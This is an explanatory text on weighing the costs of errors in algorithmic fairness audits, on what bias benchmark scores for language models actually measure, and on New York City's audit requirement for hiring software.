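Many organisations would struggle to put a number on how harmful each kind of error is. The auditing toolkit Aequitas lets them answer an easier question: whether a flag leads to punishment or help. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) report in *Aequitas* that the data scientists and policymakers who first tried the toolkit complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which fitted their problem. The team then worked with policymakers on a decision tree. If a flag leads to something punitive, such as a housing inspection that may end in a fine, users compare false positive rates or the share of flags that are mistaken. If it leads to help, such as housing assistance, they compare false negative rates or the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who turn out to have the outcome.

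This is an extreme judgement about costs, since it effectively gives one kind of error no weight. Saleiro and colleagues applied it to an American city that planned to offer preventive help to 150 of about 400,000 people who had repeatedly been through its criminal justice system. They ignored false positives because unneeded help would not hurt anyone. They also set aside the false negative rate, since 150 places could reach only a tiny fraction of those who would reoffend. That left the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and they counted the gap as a bias in the model.

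With so few places, however, this measure provides almost no information about the model. The model selected 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of white people, so the unflagged people were nearly the whole of each group and the false omission rate was practically the group's base rate. Choosing a different 150 people would barely have changed it. The rule led to a sensible choice of error to measure, but this metric could not show whether the model handled that error fairly.

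Some decisions are also hard to classify as help or punishment. A Philadelphia official might see intensive supervision as a service, while a probationer who has to report more often might see it as a penalty, and they would choose opposite measures if they followed the tree. When Saleiro and colleagues audited a tool that selected police officers for extra training or counselling, they compared both kinds of error.

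### Reading priorities off a threshold

A threshold implies a cost ratio, as with tamoxifen, so an organisation that has never chosen a ratio can still find out which one it is applying. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Facebook, explains how to do this by measuring the share of cases right at the threshold that have the outcome.

In the team's medical example, a doctor gives chemotherapy to women in risk categories where at least one in four has cancer, and to men in categories where at least one in six does. At those cut-offs, the doctor treats three women without cancer for every woman who has it, and five men without cancer for every man who has it. If the cut-offs minimise harm, the doctor is acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as needless chemotherapy for a woman and five times as bad for a man. The calculation gives people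 a reason to ask whether the doctor intends this difference or has made a mistake, perhaps by overestimating men's risk.

The method uses observed outcomes, so it works even when a tool's scores are not calibrated. Hardly any posts on a platform score exactly at the threshold, and averaging over nearby posts gives too low a figure because low scores are much more common than high ones. The team therefore fits a line through the nearby posts, giving the closest ones the most weight, and reads off the value at the threshold.

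Human reviewers don't produce scores, so for them the team borrows signal detection theory from psychology. The theory assumes that each post gives a reviewer an impression of how bad it is, and that the reviewer removes the post if the impression is stronger than some level t. Impressions of acceptable posts and of bullying posts form two bell curves of equal width, with centres a distance d apart. An analyst can work out t and d from the reviewer's error rates. If q is the share of posts that are bullying, then

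cost of a false negative / cost of a false positive = (1 − q) / q × exp(d² / 2 − t × d)

Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of acceptable posts and miss 20% of bullying posts, whichever of two groups wrote them. Then t is 1.28 and d is 2.12. If bullying makes up 20% of the first group's posts and 10% of the second's, the reviewers treat missed bullying as about 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal in the first group and about 5.6 times as bad in the second.

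Error rates can therefore be equal even when the weights are unequal, which is one of the team's main reasons for not using equal error rates as its standard. Equalising error rates usually means being more lenient with the group that posts more bullying, as if bullying by its members mattered less. A defender of equal error rates could still argue that blameless users in both groups should face the same risk of wrongful removal.

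Bakalar and colleagues separate deciding how to weigh two kinds of error from checking whether a system follows that decision. With spam, a wrongful removal mainly hurts the person who posted, and a missed case hurts readers. They say there is no single right way to weigh these harms. A platform might decide that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed case, which means removing a post only when it is at least 91% likely to be spam. Engineers can then test whether the platform applies that threshold to everyone. A platform that passes the test could still be too harsh or too lenient across the board.

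### A tolerance for unequal misses

A cost ratio by itself doesn't limit how unevenly the errors fall. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose combining stated weights with a limit on one gap. With a weight of α for false negatives and β for false positives, a developer would

minimise the sum over groups of: share of population × (α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate)

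on condition that no two groups' false negative rates differ by more than a set tolerance, such as five percentage points.

Suppose that one tool has a weighted error of 0.30 and a gap of 12 points, a second has 0.32 and 4 points, and a third has 0.40 and no gap. Exact equality would force the developer to choose the third. With a tolerance of five points, the developer can choose the second and avoid most of the extra errors. (Wu and colleagues' final formula leaves out false positives, and without them a court could get a perfect score by flagging everyone. Their discussion makes clear that both errors should count.)

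The weights are easy to misread because they apply to rates. If 10% of people have the outcome, one percentage point of the false positive rate represents nine times as many people as one point of the false negative rate. An agency that set α equal to β would therefore be treating one missed case as no worse than nine false alarms, even if it believed it was treating the two errors as equally bad.

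Choosing the tolerance is also a value judgement. Wu and colleagues concede that designers may know in advance which group will be worse off, so a five-point tolerance can amount to permission to put that group at a five-point disadvantage. Their condition also does not limit the gap in false positive rates, so a tool could meet it and still be open to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

### What people think errors cost

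None of these methods supplies the weights. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to find evidence for them by asking people to compare the harms of jail and crime directly. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim. They then chose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being burgled, and those who chose jail faced the same choice with a longer term. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for a serious assault.

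The survey asked respondents to imagine themselves in both roles. Stevenson told UVA Law that if the question had been about somebody called George going to jail, people would have assumed he had done something bad and cared less about his suffering. The survey also avoided putting prices on harms, because a rich person can pay more than a poor one to escape the same experience. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson report that nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had, and that another third had been victims of crime or had a loved one who had. The median answers in both groups were almost identical to those of the full sample.

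If these answers are roughly right, few detentions pass a cost-benefit test. In one study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the highest-risk defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent crime. If that crime is as bad as a serious assault, the detentions do 40 times as much harm as they prevent. Counting only errors would slightly understate the harm, because it would include the 39 people detained needlessly but not the fortieth, who also spends a month in jail.

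In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson and Mayson discuss their survey's limits with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, two legal scholars who invented the same method independently. The survey leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, and people may be bad at imagining jail. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

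Other evidence supports the equal-cost assumption. In national surveys of more than 12,000 people, Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) found that most Americans consider false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, and that a sizeable minority consider false acquittals worse. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* calls this a puzzle, because American criminal procedure has long treated convicting an innocent person as the far worse mistake.

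The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, since one concerns verdicts and the other concerns jail before trial. Perspective may also matter, because people can judge errors in other people's trials without imagining themselves in a cell. But anyone who wants to base the weights on public opinion will have to decide which way of asking to rely on.

### Findings that survive disagreement

People often don't need to agree on a ratio to agree on a finding. In the audit at the start of this section, let r be how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. The harm is 120r + 60 in group A and 90r + 80 in group B. Group A fares worse when

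120r + 60 > 90r + 80

which simplifies to r > 2/3.

| Cost ratio | Harm in group A | Harm in group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 120 | 125 | B |
| 2 to 3 | 140 | 140 | Neither |
| 1 to 1 | 180 | 170 | A |
| 3 to 1 | 420 | 350 | A |
| 10 to 1 | 1,260 | 980 | A |

People who think the errors equally bad, prefer a ratio of 3 to 1 or accept Blackstone's 10 to 1 can all agree on which group fares worse. Philadelphia's leaders could not agree with them, because at their ratio of 1 to 2.6 group B fares worse. The parties then need to settle only whether a false positive is at least two thirds as bad as a false negative.

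The same calculation works whenever one group has more false positives and the other has more false negatives. The tipping point is the difference in false negatives divided by the difference in false positives, both per 1,000 people. For COMPAS, it is (188 − 144) / (218 − 142), or about 0.58. On ProPublica's counts, Black defendants fared worse if we consider a wrongful flag more than about 58% as bad as a missed rearrest. Correcting the sampling mistake that Barenstein found would probably lower this figure, because the mistake inflated the false negatives.

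A careful auditor would vary the error counts and the harm each error does in each group, as well as the ratio. If group A had 110 false positives instead of 120, which could easily happen by chance, the tipping point would rise from 2/3 to 1, and the person who considers the two kinds of error equally bad would no longer see a difference between the groups. If A still had 120 false positives but each did 50% more harm than in B, perhaps because A's members have less savings, the tipping point would drop to 2/9, and even Philadelphia's leaders would find A worse off.

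### Objections to writing the weights down

A figure like 2.6 can look like a scientific result when it is closer to a negotiated guess. But people can state a weight without pretending to be exact. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* points out that nobody wants courts to acquit exactly ten guilty defendants for every innocent one they convict, and that Blackstone's number expresses a general preference. An auditor can likewise report a range of weights and the tipping point at which the audit's conclusion changes. A developer has less freedom because the software requires one number, and if the developer doesn't choose it, the software will use one that nobody has defended. Ranges can mislead too, because an auditor who knows the tipping point can choose a range that avoids it.

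Some harms may be impossible to compare. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson left out murder, rape and domestic violence because they did not expect their method to work well for these crimes. Most people would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so asking how much jail time they would accept doesn't yield a useful answer. An auditor who finds two harms incomparable can report them separately and draw a conclusion only when one group suffers more of both. A court can't do this, because wherever it sets its threshold for detention, it accepts some number of needless detentions for each serious crime it prevents, even if nobody can say why that number is right.

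It is harder to say who is entitled to choose the weights. Managers chose them in Philadelphia, and a company would choose them at Facebook, although Bakalar and colleagues recommend consulting experts and people who have experienced the harm in question. Berk thinks citizens must decide, according to the National Institute of Corrections' *Black Box Justice* (2017). But if most citizens regard false convictions and false acquittals as equally bad, a vote could remove protections that innocent defendants depend on. Stating the weights doesn't give anyone the authority to impose them, but it lets people who had no say in the choice object to something specific.

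Explicitly weighing the costs of errors doesn't always favour the accused. *Reducing Error* (2018) criticises Laudan, who argued that procedural rules should depend on the costs of both false convictions and false acquittals. Laudan estimated from admittedly meagre data that false acquittals were a much bigger problem, and called for imprisoning many more people for violent crimes. Laudan had set out each step of the argument, so the critic could attack it at its weakest point, the data.

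People also differ in how much an error hurts them. A week in jail may make one person lose a job and barely affect another. When a single patient bears both risks, a doctor can ask that patient which error is worse. A court can't let defendants choose their own thresholds, so it needs a common figure, and at best it can check whether its conclusion holds for people whom jail would hurt unusually badly. If it used group averages instead, and women do find prison worse than men do, it would have to decide whether to detain women less readily than men who pose the same risk.

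Lawyers may advise an agency against writing any of this down, since anyone suing it could use a document that states how many harmless people it is willing to detain. The risk is greatest when the weights or tolerances differ by race. Wu and colleagues warn that deliberately giving one racial group a lower error rate would cause significant legal controversy, and that American law generally requires such measures to be narrowly tailored. Using the same ratio for everyone avoids that difficulty. Leaving the ratio unstated protects an agency less than it seems to, because an opposing expert with access to its records could use Facebook's method to calculate the ratio it has been applying.

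People who weigh errors one case at a time may also miss how a rule changes the system around it. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that Blackstone's principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and could make them worse off. For example, legislators who know that courts acquit readily might raise the penalties for everyone convicted, including the innocent. This is a reason to revise a ratio after seeing its effects, which is easier when the ratio is written down.

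The most fundamental objection is to weighing a person's liberty against other people's safety at all. Stevenson and Mayson expect some readers to say that the state may never lock up a mentally competent person solely to prevent a future crime. They reply that American law already permits pretrial detention when the interest in safety "outweighs" the interest in liberty, and that they take this test as given without endorsing it. They argue that unexamined weighing can hide judgements about whose welfare matters, and they suspect that current practice discounts the suffering of people who have been arrested.

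That reply works against officials who claim to be weighing costs and benefits, but not against someone who rejects the law. That person can still use the numbers to show that the system fails by its own standard. They can also treat rights as a limit, so that an agency first rules out anything it may not do to anyone and applies a cost ratio only to the remaining decisions. Amsterdam's Participation Council took this kind of position when it objected to using any algorithm on welfare applicants.

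## What bias scores for language models capture

A bias score for a language model usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *BBQ* (2021) introduced one of the best known, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its questions are about documented stereotypes of protected groups along nine social dimensions, such as age, race and gender, chosen for English speakers in the United States.

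The answer choices for each question are two people and "unknown". In an invented example of this form, a 75-year-old man and a 25-year-old man were trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the question is who was struggling with the app. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the question is ambiguous and the right answer is "unknown". A disambiguated version adds the missing fact, for example that the younger man kept asking for help, which makes him the right answer. In other disambiguated questions the facts fit the stereotype, so a model can't do well by always contradicting stereotypes.

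### How the answers become a score

The score depends on which person the model names when it names anyone. Let r be the share of those answers that fit the stereotype:

r = answers toward the stereotype / all answers that name a person

There are two formulas, given here as they appear in *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on finding compliance risks while training language models:

disambiguated score = 100 × (2r − 1)

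ambiguous score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

The disambiguated score runs from −100, when every named person contradicts the stereotype, to 100, when every one fits it. The ambiguous score can reach those extremes only if the model never gives the correct answer, "unknown". Suppose a model answers 1,000 disambiguated questions, and the facts fit the stereotype in half of them. It gets those 500 right, but in the other half it names the stereotypical person 100 times and answers correctly 400 times. It has named the stereotypical person in 600 of 1,000 answers, so r is 0.6 and the score is 20. A model that made no mistakes on these questions would score 0.

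(To avoid dividing by zero, *MASCRDM* counts the number of named people as at least one. A model that answered "unknown" to every disambiguated question would therefore have an r of 0 and a score of −100, which looks like extreme bias against stereotypes from a model that never named anybody.)

The score for ambiguous questions includes the error rate because naming anyone in those questions is a mistake, and a model that rarely makes this mistake should score near zero. The table shows results for three invented models on 1,000 ambiguous questions.

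| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" (correct) | 980 | 600 | 600 |
| Errors toward the stereotype | 20 | 200 | 300 |
| Errors against the stereotype | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| r | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bias score | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Harm if both errors are equally bad | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Harm if errors toward the stereotype are three times as bad | 60 | 800 | 1,000 |

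Model B gave 200 stereotypical answers, ten times as many as model A. But it has a perfect bias score, which *MASCRDM* would read as "balanced behavior".

A little algebra shows why. Every named person is an error here, so 1 − accuracy equals (toward + against) / all questions. And 2r − 1 equals (toward − against) / (toward + against). Multiplying the two gives

ambiguous score = 100 × (toward − against) / all questions

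*JBBQ* (2024), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, uses this simpler version without the factor of 100. It takes the formula from KoBBQ, an earlier adaptation, partly because, on its reading, the original formulas calculate the score for one kind of question from the score for the other. That would be misleading if a model behaved differently on the two kinds.

In the simpler version, each error against a stereotype cancels one error toward it. This treats the two errors as equally bad, but it also counts them together as no harm, when they would normally count as twice the harm of one.

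The subtraction lets the bias score distinguish guessing from reliance on a stereotype, which accuracy can't do, as models B and C show. A model that misreads the text and guesses will name the older man about as often as the younger one, while a model that relies on a stereotype will mostly name the older man. The score measures the direction of the errors, and people are wrong to treat it as a measure of how much stereotyping there is.

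Whether the two errors deserve equal weight is debatable. Saying without evidence that a young man can't use a phone is as unfounded as saying it of an old man, but older people often hear this about themselves, so repeating it may do them more harm. If developers publish both counts, readers can apply their own weights, which they can't do if they see only a score of zero.

The ambiguous score also can't exceed the error rate in either direction. A 99% accurate model will score between −1% and 1% even if all its errors follow a stereotype, so scores will tend toward zero as models become more accurate. *BBQ* warns that a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

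### The audit of four stereotype datasets

Much of the current criticism of these tests goes back to *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2021), which audited four datasets of stereotype tests. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how two of the four work. CrowS-Pairs compares how probable a model considers two nearly identical sentences, such as two expressing surprise that an astrophysicist made a discovery, one about a woman and the other about a man. WinoBias tests whether a model takes "her" to mean the secretary or the physician in a sentence that mentions both.

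Such tests work only if the group is the only difference between the two versions. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, the audit found typos, missing words and pairs that changed several things at once. If one sentence is about an old man and the other about a young woman, a difference in probability could be due to age or gender. Some pairs contrasted groups or attributes that can't sensibly be compared. Others applied American cultural norms although the tests were meant for English speakers everywhere.

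The salmon in the title comes from an item about an exchange student whose liking for Norwegian salmon might influence their extracurricular choices. Even if a model associates Norwegians with salmon, it is hard to say who is harmed. A flaw like this is worse than a typo, because the item would have little to do with harmful stereotyping even if its spelling were corrected.

Van der Wal and colleagues also report that, for some bias measures, researchers have found little or no evidence of correlation with other bias measures or with harm in actual use. One early test compared how closely a model's internal representations of words were related to lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. It sometimes gave contradictory results when researchers replaced a list with another of similar meaning.

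Poor documentation is common among benchmarks generally. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review by itself doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an unvalidated test may still work, even though its users have been given no reason to think it does.

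### Wording and answer format

Even well-constructed questions can produce an unstable score. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) presented 200 stereotypical statements in many different ways to eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. There were 20 statements in each of ten categories, such as religion and disability.

In one experiment, Gan and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five wordings of the same question. In 274 of 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%), at least one wording produced a different answer from the others. Language models can also give different answers to an identical question, so the researchers repeated questions without changing the wording as a check. Answers changed in 6.3% of cases over three identical questions and in 10.5% over three different wordings. Wording therefore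 has an effect of its own, but more than half of the changes in that comparison would have occurred even with the same wording.

Even across all 200 statements, the share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 percentage points depending on how the question was worded. If a company rejected any model that endorsed more than 30% of the statements, a model that ranged from 24% to 38% would pass or fail depending on which of five equivalent questions the company used.

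Rankings were more stable. The models ranked in nearly the same order under four of the five wordings, and most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking. Changing the type of task affected the order more. Gan and colleagues rewrote the statements in the style of four existing benchmarks, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, and compared every pair of models. In 9 of the 28 pairs, the model that looked less biased in one format looked more biased in another, and in five of those pairs the reversal was too clear to attribute to chance. The rewritten items only imitated the benchmarks, though, and a manual check of 200 of the 800 found critical faults in 17. All nine reversals remained when the faulty items were left out.

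They also asked models for a choice and an explanation, and had three of the eight models judge whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype.

| | Explanation endorses the stereotype | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Choice fits the stereotype | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Choice does not | 3.0% | 35.5% |

In about a third of responses, the model's choice and explanation disagreed, nearly always because it chose the stereotypical option but didn't endorse the stereotype in its explanation. For example, a model might choose "the old man forgot the name" as the more likely sentence and then write that memory varies from person to person. An audit that counted only choices would find stereotypes in 61.5% of responses, compared with 33.3% if it counted only explanations.

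Gan and colleagues don't claim that either figure is right. Choosing the likelier sentence isn't the same as approving of it, and a model's explanation may not reveal why it chose as it did. Requiring an explanation also seems to affect the choice, since the choices matched those in the ordinary format only 61.2% of the time.

### Whether bias tests agree with one another

Two tests of the same construct should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks on which models barely differed or the answers were in the wrong format. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of the remaining 48, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the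 same order and −1 means the reverse order.

Scores on different tests of bias often disagreed, with many correlations close to zero or negative, whereas scores on tests of capabilities such as reasoning mostly agreed. A company could therefore choose the model that scored as less biased on one test and find that the model it rejected scored as less biased on another.

Bias scores depended more on the design of the test than on the group it was about. Scores on BBQ's gender questions agreed far more with scores on its race questions than with other tests of gender bias. If gender bias and racial bias were stable properties of a model, the different tests of gender bias should have agreed. Across the bias tests, the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

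BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average strength of the correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Desai and colleagues' explanation is that a model told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asked which of them is strong, may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it failed to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer. The result held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so weak early models do not account for it.

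BBQ accuracy may still be related to bias, since models that reason better may also rely less on stereotypes. The study also did not separate out general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once. But when a developer reports higher BBQ accuracy as progress on bias, the gain may come mostly from better reading comprehension.

Another test in the study shows how accurate information can look like bias. DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model facts about a person, including race, gender, age and education, and has it predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark measures demographic parity as the gap between groups in the share predicted to earn that much. A model with more accurate information about income inequality may predict larger gaps and so receive a worse score. Someone who used such predictions to set credit limits might still want them to be equal across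 groups, but equal predictions would be wrong for someone studying poverty.

Bias tests that agree only weakly may still be well made, because bias may be several different things, and tests of different things ought to disagree. When a benchmark's makers haven't said what they meant to measure, Desai and colleagues can't tell whether the tests are flawed or measure different things. Either way, one test can't substitute for the others.

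A related worry is that models learn to give acceptable answers to questions that are obviously about prejudice. Bai and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study associations that people may not admit to. For example, a model might deny that women are worse managers but still choose a man's name for "office" and a woman's name for "home" when asked to match words with names. The researchers found such associations across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models that appeared unbiased on standard tests.

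Matching words to names is a strange task, and a model that has to choose may rely on common patterns in its training text that it does not apply in other tasks. Bai and colleagues therefore also had models make decisions about pairs of people, and found bias in those decisions too. This result is more worrying because employers and landlords choose between people.

### What three stereotype metrics assume

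*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, by Kimberly Truong, Annette Zimmermann and Hoda Heidari, uses a three-part scheme for describing unfairness to identify the assumptions behind three bias metrics for text that a model writes freely. The scheme's parts are the harm or benefit at stake, morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference, and morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference.

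| | Marked Personas | Counterfactual Sentiment Bias | Psycholinguistic Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Describe yourself as a Black woman, or as a white woman | Complete a sentence about a friend who is a baker, or an accountant | Write a story about a janitor's day, or an office worker's |
| What it measures | Words that set one group's descriptions apart from the dominant group's | Distance between the two groups' sentiment scores | Average emotional rating of the words, from a dictionary that psychologists rated |
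| Harm | Stereotyping and exclusion | Linking a group with negative sentiment | Linking a group with negative emotions |
| Morally arbitrary factors | Gender, race | Gender, country, occupation | Gender, race, occupation, religion |
| Morally decisive factors | None | None | None |

All three are supposed to detect stereotyping, but they would detect different examples. If a model describes Black women's skin as "melanin-infused" and white women mainly through their achievements, the first metric may register the contrast. A sentiment score might register only that both descriptions are positive, and it can miss patronising praise for the same reason. The dictionary method processes each word separately, so it can miss their combined meaning.

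The results can't be combined either, because one metric counts words, another measures a distance between distributions, and the third averages ratings on scales of 1 to 9 and 1 to 5. None has a threshold for an acceptable result, and one threshold may not suit every use. According to the paper, a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time might be tolerable as a general assistant but not in mental health support.

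The most debatable assumption, in the last row of the table, is that no factors are morally decisive, so any difference between groups counts as unfair. But a janitor's day may be more tiring than an office worker's, and describing both as equally relaxing would then be less truthful. The paper argues that working conditions, pay and hours may justify some differences in sentiment.

Poor average pay may explain why some fictional janitors are unhappy, but it doesn't justify making nearly all of them miserable and nearly all office workers confident. A metric that compares averages can't distinguish a realistic difference from an exaggerated one without a realistic benchmark, and people will disagree about what that is. The scheme also doesn't specify how serious each harm is. The paper recommends giving priority to harms that are common, severe or concentrated on particular groups, and asking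 the people affected instead of guessing.

### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Some questions have different right answers for different groups. American law requires men, but not women, to register for a possible military draft. A model that told both young men and young women that they had to register would treat the sexes equally but give the women false information. Van der Wal and colleagues write that a system that detects heart conditions may need to take a patient's sex into account.

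Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of about 16,000 questions for such cases, covering eight scenarios, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). Some questions depend on facts, like the one about the draft. Others depend on values, such as whether it does more harm to call Muslims terrorists than to call girls terrorists. The benchmark measures difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently when the question calls for it, and contextual awareness, its ability to do so only in those cases.

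Suppose 100 questions call for treating groups differently and 100 call for treating them alike. A model that always treats groups alike will get the first 100 wrong and the second 100 right. A conventional bias test contains only questions of the second kind, so this model would get a perfect score on it.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* reports that the more capable models did very well on contextual awareness but often failed on difference awareness, and that the findings contradicted those of popular fairness benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also found that common ways of reducing bias can make difference awareness worse, which makes sense if those methods teach a model to ignore groups altogether.

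An instruction can have the same effect. Desai and colleagues included both of these measures among their bias tests, but the instruction they list for both tells models that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Following this instruction would make a model score badly on difference awareness. The ranking of models on that test may therefore partly reflect how closely they follow the instruction, so its weak agreement with other bias tests is hard to interpret.

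Anyone can look up the answers to the questions about facts, but the questions about values need somebody to decide which differences matter, and critics of the answer key may have a reasonable alternative. Someone who thinks the law should never distinguish between groups can still accept that a model should describe the military draft correctly, but may reject the claim that the same insult is worse for one group than for another. A single total for both kinds of question would not show which kind a model had failed.

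### What developers report

When developers release a model, they usually summarise its safety tests in a system card or model card. Desai and colleagues list eleven releases between April 2025 and March 2026 and the benchmarks from their study that each one used. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported BBQ accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Opus 4.6. BBQ accuracy was the most commonly reported figure, but it tracks reasoning more closely than bias.

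Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports in its overview of safeguards that both models generally perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, or bias and integrity. Anthropic draws the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.

The statement that the new models performed "similarly" to earlier ones describes only how much they changed. It is reassuring if the earlier models handled such prompts well, but if they shared a flaw, the new ones probably have it too. The statement also covers several subjects at once, so a slight improvement on usage policy and a slight decline on bias could both count as "similar". A reader who cares about bias would need the separate results.

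### Using a flawed test to catch changes

An imperfect bias test is easiest to defend when it is used to compare a model with its predecessor. Developers change their models constantly, and a change meant to improve coding can make a model worse at something else. Running a few thousand fixed questions costs little. If the share of stereotypical answers doubles between versions, developers have reason to investigate, even if nobody can say exactly what the original share meant.

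Van der Wal and colleagues make a broader case for measuring bias with imperfect tools. They point out that psychologists have made progress in studying intelligence without agreeing on one definition. Knowing a model's internal biases can also help developers predict how it will behave in new applications, although they still have to test those predictions. They warn that poor measures can create a false sense of security. This danger is smaller when developers use a test only to detect problems and don't treat a clean result as proof of safety.

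A bias score can serve as an alarm only if it responds to at least some kinds of stereotyping. A score that tracked only a model's reading ability would also rise and fall, but for reasons unrelated to bias. Using a score as an alarm doesn't require agreement about what fairness is, or a threshold below which a model counts as fair.

The conditions of the test also have to stay the same. Gan and colleagues found that an equivalent wording could move a score by as much as 14 points, so a developer who rewrites the questions between releases may mistake the new wording for a new model. Even with identical questions, some movement is chance. Suppose that a model makes 50 errors toward stereotypes and 30 against them on 1,000 ambiguous questions, for a score of 2. If the questions are like a random sample, the standard error is

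100 × √((0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 points

A difference of less than about 2.5 points between two versions with similar results could easily be chance. Comparing the versions question by question may detect smaller changes, because some of the same questions will be hard for both.

A developer who monitors only the bias score can miss a large change in a model's errors. If one version makes 20 errors toward stereotypes and 20 against, and the next makes 200 of each, the score is 0 both times. Accuracy would fall in this case, but it would stay the same if the errors shifted from 200 of each to 300 toward stereotypes and 100 against. Tracking the two counts separately would reveal both changes without extra testing.

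Comparisons over time become unreliable if the questions get into the training data, since a model may have learned the answers without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Keeping some questions private helps, but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Making the questions more varied also takes little extra effort. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model, measuring how far each result fell from the model's average over all 360 question templates. The error averaged 10.6 points when all 200 responses came from one template and 1.9 points when they were spread at random across the templates. The full average isn't the true amount of bias, and it weights every condition equally, however rare it is in practice. But a developer who draws such a mixed set once and reuses it for every release gets a score that depends much less on the quirks of a single question.

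## What passing a bias audit shows

In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines that use a simple fairness metric to check whether employers' hiring tests and other selection procedures discriminate. New York City later based a law about hiring software on the same calculation, and people now talk about software that has "passed" a bias audit.

### The four-fifths rule

An employer's selection rate for a group is the share of that group's applicants it selects. The guidelines are published by the EEOC (2024), the federal commission that enforces employment discrimination law. Under them, agencies generally regard a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer selects 50% of male applicants, selecting less than 40% of female applicants would be such evidence.

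The ratio of selection rates doesn't by itself establish whether a procedure has adverse impact. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. When a procedure has adverse impact, the agencies consider it discriminatory unless the employer validates it, for example with evidence that its scores predict job performance. Qualifications therefore matter only after adverse impact has been found.

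Under the guidelines, if a hiring process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't examine its parts. A test that rejects many women can therefore go unexamined if later interviews favour women enough to make up for it.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main calculation:

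impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

The auditor calculates this for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The required calculation does not cover age or disability.

This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, so it takes no account of qualifications, error rates or the cost of each error.

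If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a gap between groups among the top scorers, which matters if the employer interviews only them. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50 scorers, and they are 45 men and 5 women, it will interview 9% of the men and 1% of the women.

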